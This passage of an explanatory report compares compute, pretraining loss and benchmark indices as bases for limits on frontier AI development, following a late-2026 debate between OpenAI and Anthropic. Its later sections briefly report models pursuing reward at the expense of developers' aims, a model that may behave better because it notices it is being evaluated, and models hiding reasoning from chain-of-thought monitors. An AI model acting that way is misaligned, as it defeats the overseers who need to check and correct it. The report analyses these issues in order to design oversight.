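4. Find the compute at which the reference curve reaches that loss.

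If the new model was trained with 10²⁵ operations and the reference recipe would have needed 5 × 10²⁵ to match it, the new model's effective compute is 5 × 10²⁵ operations.

Several developers tied testing to effective compute in the first versions of their safety policies. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) called for new tests for dangerous abilities whenever effective compute had grown fourfold. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2023) called for them at every doubling, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (2024) aimed for every sixfold increase. Developers wanted to test at regular steps in capability, and raw compute would not have reflected gains from better training methods.

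The standard estimate of how fast training methods improve comes from Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They collected over 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a given perplexity halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. That is a reduction by a factor of 2.8 a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. At the central rate, matching the performance of a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 10²⁵ in a little over two years.

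A single rate may be the wrong way to describe this progress, though. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) tested the main innovations of those years on small models. These innovations explained less than a hundredfold of the 22,000-fold gain that the paper took from the earlier estimate. Most of the rest came from the switch from LSTMs, an older type of network, to transformers, whose advantage grows with scale. The gain in effective compute from an innovation can therefore depend on the scale at which it is used. The same innovation might multiply effective compute by 5 for a university and by 500 for a frontier developer (invented figures).

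Magic's factor of 50 would take nearly four years at Ho and colleagues' rate. But that factor compares two developers, so it mostly shows how much training recipes can differ at one time.

In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, contestants train a small language model to a fixed loss of 3.28 as fast as they can on the same eight chips. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 people submitted 77 records and cut the time by a factor of more than 15. Some of the speedup came from code that uses the chips more efficiently, which reduces training time but not the number of operations. A technique that works at 124 million parameters also may not help a model a thousand times larger.

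### What a fall from 0.91 to 0.76 is worth

GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91 on OpenAI's code, and GPT-6.2 Astra has about 0.76. To express the difference as effective compute, take the power law with a floor:

$$L = E + \lambda\,C^{-\eta} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{C_2}{C_1} = \left(\frac{L_1 - E}{L_2 - E}\right)^{1/\eta}$$

Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that loss falls roughly as compute to the power −0.05. With η = 0.05, the outer exponent is 20, so a small change inside the bracket changes the compute ratio greatly. For a fall in loss from 0.91 to 0.76, the ratio is (0.91/0.76)²⁰, or about 37, if the floor E is 0, and (0.41/0.26)²⁰, or about 9,000, if the floor is 0.5.

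Nobody knows the floor for OpenAI's test text, except that it must lie below 0.732, the lowest loss OpenAI has reported. With the exponent fixed, the floor dominates the answer:

| Floor, E | Compute ratio with η = 0.05 | Compute ratio with η adjusted to the floor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37 | 37 |
| 0.3 | 280 | 44 |
| 0.5 | 9,000 | 61 |
| 0.6 | 560,000 | 91 |

The last column allows for the fact that Kaplan and colleagues fitted their exponent without a floor. If part of the loss can never go away, the rest must be falling faster to produce the same overall decline. At a loss of 0.91, the total falls by 0.05% for each 1% of extra compute if

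$$\eta = 0.05 \times \frac{0.91}{0.91 - E}$$

For a floor of 0.5, this gives an exponent of 0.11 and a ratio of 61. A developer that has measured the slope of its own curve near 0.91 can narrow the range a lot, but an outsider who has only the two losses and borrows an exponent from a different recipe and kind of text could justify almost any figure in the table.

A safety policy that calls for tests at each fourfold step would require two rounds of testing between the same two models if the factor is 37, and six if it is 9,000. A limit written directly in nats avoids the conversion, but someone still has to decide how much a fall of 0.05 nats matters.

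### The loss records of OpenAI and Anthropic

Pachocki's chart, published on November 22, 2026, covers 13 models. Loss barely changed for almost three years after GPT-4, except with GPT-4.5. According to Don't Worry About the Vase, pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3. An unreleased model had reached a loss of 0.732 by November.

Cotra and Denain report two rates, 0.022 a year at first and 0.156 a year later. These are the slopes of two straight lines fitted to this record without the unreleased model. The lines meet in February 2026, and the second is about seven times as steep. Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown instead, because each further fall in loss takes more compute than the last.

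Anthropic's loss also began to fall faster, but the change was smaller than OpenAI's. 机器之心 gives a loss of 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 and 0.250 for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, a decline of about 0.020 a year. An internal model reached 0.225 in November, a decline of about 0.043 a year since April. The two companies' losses are in different units, but dividing each company's later rate by its earlier one cancels the units. By this rough calculation, Anthropic's rate of decline doubled while OpenAI's increased sevenfold. An industry-wide change therefore probably doesn't fully explain OpenAI's acceleration.

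In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) criticized METR's analysis for leaving out what gw considers the default explanation. In gw's account, OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. Around March 2026 it finished a model code-named Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then also use computing power that it had been unable to use before, in a few successively larger runs. Outside estimates put the largest training runs at three to four months, and gw counts five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra, so there was time for such runs.

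If that explanation is right, the steep part of the curve comes from clearing a backlog, and the curve should flatten. If AI systems that do research caused the speed-up, it could continue or get steeper. OpenAI's flat stretch and Anthropic's milder bend both fit the backlog explanation better. Pachocki also writes that an avalanche of pretraining advances might come as soon as 2027, so he presumably doesn't count the gains of 2026 as one. Part of the break could still come from how OpenAI measures loss, as Toby Ord suspects.

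The explanation matters for any limit. Suppose that developers had agreed on a limit of 0.70, measured on OpenAI's text. Starting from 0.732, OpenAI would reach it at these times:

| Assumed decline | Per year | Time to reach 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Rate since February 2026 | 0.156 | 2.5 months |
| Average from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.057 | 7 months |
| Rate before 2026 | 0.022 | 17 months |

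The middle row is the natural guess if OpenAI was catching up. Cotra and Denain also discuss what further data would help, such as each model's training compute. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's losses plotted against that compute. If most of the fall in loss came with a large increase in compute, OpenAI mainly scaled up, but if compute hardly rose, OpenAI improved its training recipe. In that case, its small-scale experiments from 2024 and 2025 would show whether the improvements had accumulated over two years or arrived suddenly.

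### Pachocki's common limits

Pachocki published the record to support a proposal about "pacing", deliberately slowing the development of the most capable models. Its central premise is that surprising new abilities come mainly from better compression. If so, a measure based on perplexity tracks the source of those abilities, and will still do so when AI systems carry out most of the research. Pachocki expects that once losses reach 0.68 to 0.70, today's methods of auditing models will work less well and models will more often recognize that they are being tested or trained.

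Under the proposal in the key paragraph, which Davidmanheim quotes in full, developers would agree on how to evaluate such models, and on how to attack each other's safety arguments, by the time anyone first uses one. They would also adopt common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements". Nobody would cross the first limit until the ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. Further limits would follow.

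Tying a loss limit to a milestone in monitoring makes sense because what a model can work out without a visible chain of thought follows pretraining loss fairly closely. The limit would therefore directly restrain the growth of reasoning that overseers can't read. The case is weaker for dangers that come from long, visible reasoning. The limit would also need the "other measurements" and have to account for depth of computation, because a looped model like GPT-6 Astra can do more silent reasoning than would be expected from its loss.

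Loss also has practical advantages. As 机器之心 summarizes the case, loss captures a broad range of abilities in one number, doesn't saturate as benchmarks do, and can indicate abilities that nobody has thought to test. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning begins, which is when some of the risk may arise.

METR's Ajeya Cotra called perplexity a natural metric to build limits around. Tenobrus, who also works at METR but was speaking personally, wasn't sure it was exactly the right metric but thought it much better than compute alone, because better compute efficiency accounts for so much of the recent acceleration. Don't Worry About the Vase, which collects these reactions, adds that losses needn't be comparable between companies at first, since the path within each company matters most. That is true for transparency, but limits on loss would need either comparable numbers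 or a separate limit for each company.

Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project list the four difficulties that Pachocki concedes: losses are hard to compare across companies, they don't correspond to any evaluation one could act on, they miss progress outside pretraining, and their floor is unknown. They think the unknown floor and the lack of a link to evaluations only make it hard to decide when to stop, and they would slow down now in any case. In their simplified version of the proposal, nobody trains a model with a lower loss than today's for at least the next few months. This freeze doesn't depend on the forecast about 0.68 to 0.70, because nobody needs to know what the next level would bring, but it doesn't help with choosing the limit after that.

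### Kaplan's three objections

Kaplan replied on December 4, 2026, with Anthropic's own loss curve. Kaplan objects only to basing a limit on loss, and the two companies agree on much else. Kaplan wants to avoid AI systems building their own successors without human oversight, a form of recursive self-improvement. On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had announced that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment.

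One objection to limits based on loss is that loss doesn't reflect capability gained through reinforcement learning. A limit of 0.89 on OpenAI's scale would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the considerably more capable o3. Pachocki acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning doesn't reduce a model's perplexity, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best ECI score began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models arrived. The trend in OpenAI's loss didn't change until almost two years later, so anyone tracking only loss in 2024 and 2025 would have concluded that OpenAI was making no progress.

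This objection is decisive against a limit on loss alone, but Pachocki didn't propose one. How much a loss limit would slow progress depends on how much post-training can improve current base models. Ivanov's estimate suggests that open-weight models would still improve about half as fast. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that post-training alone could turn existing base models into an AI researcher better than any human, which could then build more capable systems despite the limit.

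Kaplan also objects that developers could raise their measured loss with almost no sacrifice. 机器之心 relays one way to do this, which is to change the learning-rate schedule at the end of pretraining, and this hardly amounts to cheating. If loss brings restrictions, a team choosing between two equally good recipes will prefer the one with the worse loss, and after enough such choices a given loss will no longer indicate the same capability as before.

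The argument about incentives is stronger. Customers don't pay for a low pretraining loss, so a developer can raise it without losing sales. To lower its score on a benchmark index, a developer has to sell a worse product or lie about its best one, and auditors have a better chance of catching a lie. But this holds only for models on sale. A company can keep its strongest model for internal research, where a poor public score wouldn't hurt it, and internal models are the most likely to speed up AI development.

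The remaining objection is that if developers can't improve pretraining, they will put more reinforcement learning on top of smaller base models, and might even slip next-token prediction into that stage. Kaplan thinks this could be riskier. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earns reward, so a badly designed task can teach a model to pursue high scores at the expense of what its developers wanted. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports that flawed tasks at Anthropic contributed to some recent incidents.

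As evidence that better pretraining is the safer route, Kaplan compares four models that went through post-training in the same batch. An automated audit scored their misaligned behavior, with lower scores being better:

| Model, from weakest to strongest base | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

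This is a rare comparison of alignment in frontier models with different base models and similar post-training, and it suggests that a stronger base model learns more from the same alignment training. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the model most aware that it was being evaluated, so some of its good behavior may have been a response to the evaluation. The larger of the four models also have lower loss, so the scores can't show whether size or loss matters.

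The comparison also doesn't test the objection it is meant to support. Kaplan worries that more reinforcement learning on a given base model makes it less aligned, but these models had similar post-training on different base models. To test this, Anthropic could train one base model with two amounts of reinforcement learning and run the same audit on both. The first part of the worry, that a cap on pretraining would lead to more reinforcement learning, needs less proof, because a company would use the computing power it couldn't use for pretraining on something else.

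OpenAI, however, is concerned that stronger base models hide more of their reasoning. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan accepts the finding, and adds that Claude Mythos 5.1 can control its chain of thought better than earlier Claude models could. Kaplan answers that monitors get stronger along with pretraining. A stronger monitor would probably catch more subtle hints in a chain of thought, but no monitor can read a step that the model never wrote down. His answer therefore relies on white-box monitors, and developers still have to show that these work well enough, which is close to the milestone Pachocki suggested.

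### Anthropic's alternative

Anthropic would keep loss as an early warning and add measures that cover the finished model:

- its overall ability after post-training, on an index such as ECI
- its ability to evade monitoring, in internal tests designed for this
- how much AI speeds up the company's own AI research, and how far people remain involved

Both companies have committed to embedded evaluators, who are outside auditors with employee-like access and could test models before release. Anthropic also suggests waiting some days after training ends before using a new model for research on AI capabilities, so that evaluators have time to test it.

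On November 30, Don't Worry About the Vase complained that Anthropic said it preferred capability evaluations but had not named a concrete metric. Kaplan's reply addresses this complaint. The proposal also better fits the danger both companies describe, because a model's contribution to AI research is closer to recursive self-improvement than its skill at predicting code is.

Using several measures makes an agreement more complex, because developers need a rule for when the measures conflict, as loss and AECI do for GPT-4.5 and o3. If crossing any one threshold stops development, the agreement is as strict as its strictest measure, and one bad measurement can halt a company for no reason. If development stops only when a model crosses every threshold, a developer can continue by manipulating the most easily manipulated measure, probably loss.

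### Caps on compute instead of models

In the comments on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argues that restricting which models a company may create, as these proposals all do, is a bad way to slow AI development. Research on better algorithms continues, so the company accumulates improvements that it isn't allowed to use. If China then steals them, Stein-Perlman expects the slowdown to end abruptly. Stein-Perlman adds that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume. Stein-Perlman's first choice is a cap on compute, and the second is a delay before companies may deploy new models.

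Larsen and colleagues call the accumulated progress an overhang. Suppose a limit holds loss at 0.73 for a year, and research meanwhile makes 0.65 (an invented figure) attainable. When the limit ends, or a company breaks it, the next model's loss can drop by 0.08 in one step. People would have no chance to study the models in between, and studying them was much of the reason for going slowly.

Other methods of limiting AI development also create an overhang, meaning unused capacity that companies could draw on later. If companies move computing power from capabilities research to other uses, they can move it back. If they delay deployment, they accumulate capable models they haven't used. Larsen and colleagues argue that an overhang makes a limit harmful only if the later rush does more harm than the extra time did good. They conclude that a loss limit would be good but less good than the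 alternatives. They would like it much better if it also restricted pretraining research and had a third party judge compliance. Pachocki's post doesn't name a third party.

The EU's threshold applies to the training of one model, and developers can avoid it by training more efficiently. A compute cap in this sense covers all the computing power that a company puts into AI research, including experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Kaplan, who considers compute a poor measure of a single model's capability, still calls it perhaps the most important resource for AI research. So it is consistent to think that a training total of 10²⁶ operations is weak evidence of how dangerous a model is and that capping a company's chips would slow the company down. Algorithms would still improve under such a cap, but more slowly, because researchers need compute to find out which ideas work.

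Davidmanheim defended loss as harder to game than most metrics, but agreed with Stein-Perlman that limiting pretraining alone is fundamentally insufficient. Davidmanheim would start by stopping all training until there are agreed rules.

### Scoring the three measures

The four demands on a capability axis give different winners:

| Demand | Training compute | Pretraining loss | Benchmark index |
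|---|---|---|---|
| Same meaning for every developer | Poor: equal compute can give very different models | Fair: needs a shared text and a correction for tokenizers | Good, if everyone runs the tests in the same way |
| Predicts what models can do | Poor across recipes | Good for similar base models, fair for finished ones | Good on tasks like those in the index |
| Available early | Good: known before training | Good: forecast before training, measured during it | Poor: needs a finished model |
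| Hard to manipulate | Good: outsiders can check chips and power | Poor if self-reported, fair with full audits | Fair: hiding ability costs sales, but not for internal models |

The score for compute in the last row depends on which computation is counted. With distillation, for example, a small model's training appears to use little compute. The EU's rule addresses this by including the compute used to generate synthetic data, but an outside estimate based on one cluster of chips would miss that compute. Compute has one advantage over loss that the table doesn't show, which is that a count of all training operations includes reinforcement learning.

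Benchmark indices may not keep performing well as measures of capability. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. Each new generation of models requires new, harder tests. Loss avoids this problem because it can be measured on any new text.

A limit on benchmark scores would also reverse developers' usual incentive. Developers now try to score as high as they can, and critics worry about inflated results. Under a limit, developers would want to score just below it, and evaluators would have to prove that a model can do more than its scores indicate. They would need to fine-tune the model themselves and see whether its scores jump. Checking a reported loss would require the same access, so embedding evaluators with developers would matter more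 than choosing between a limit on scores and a limit on loss.
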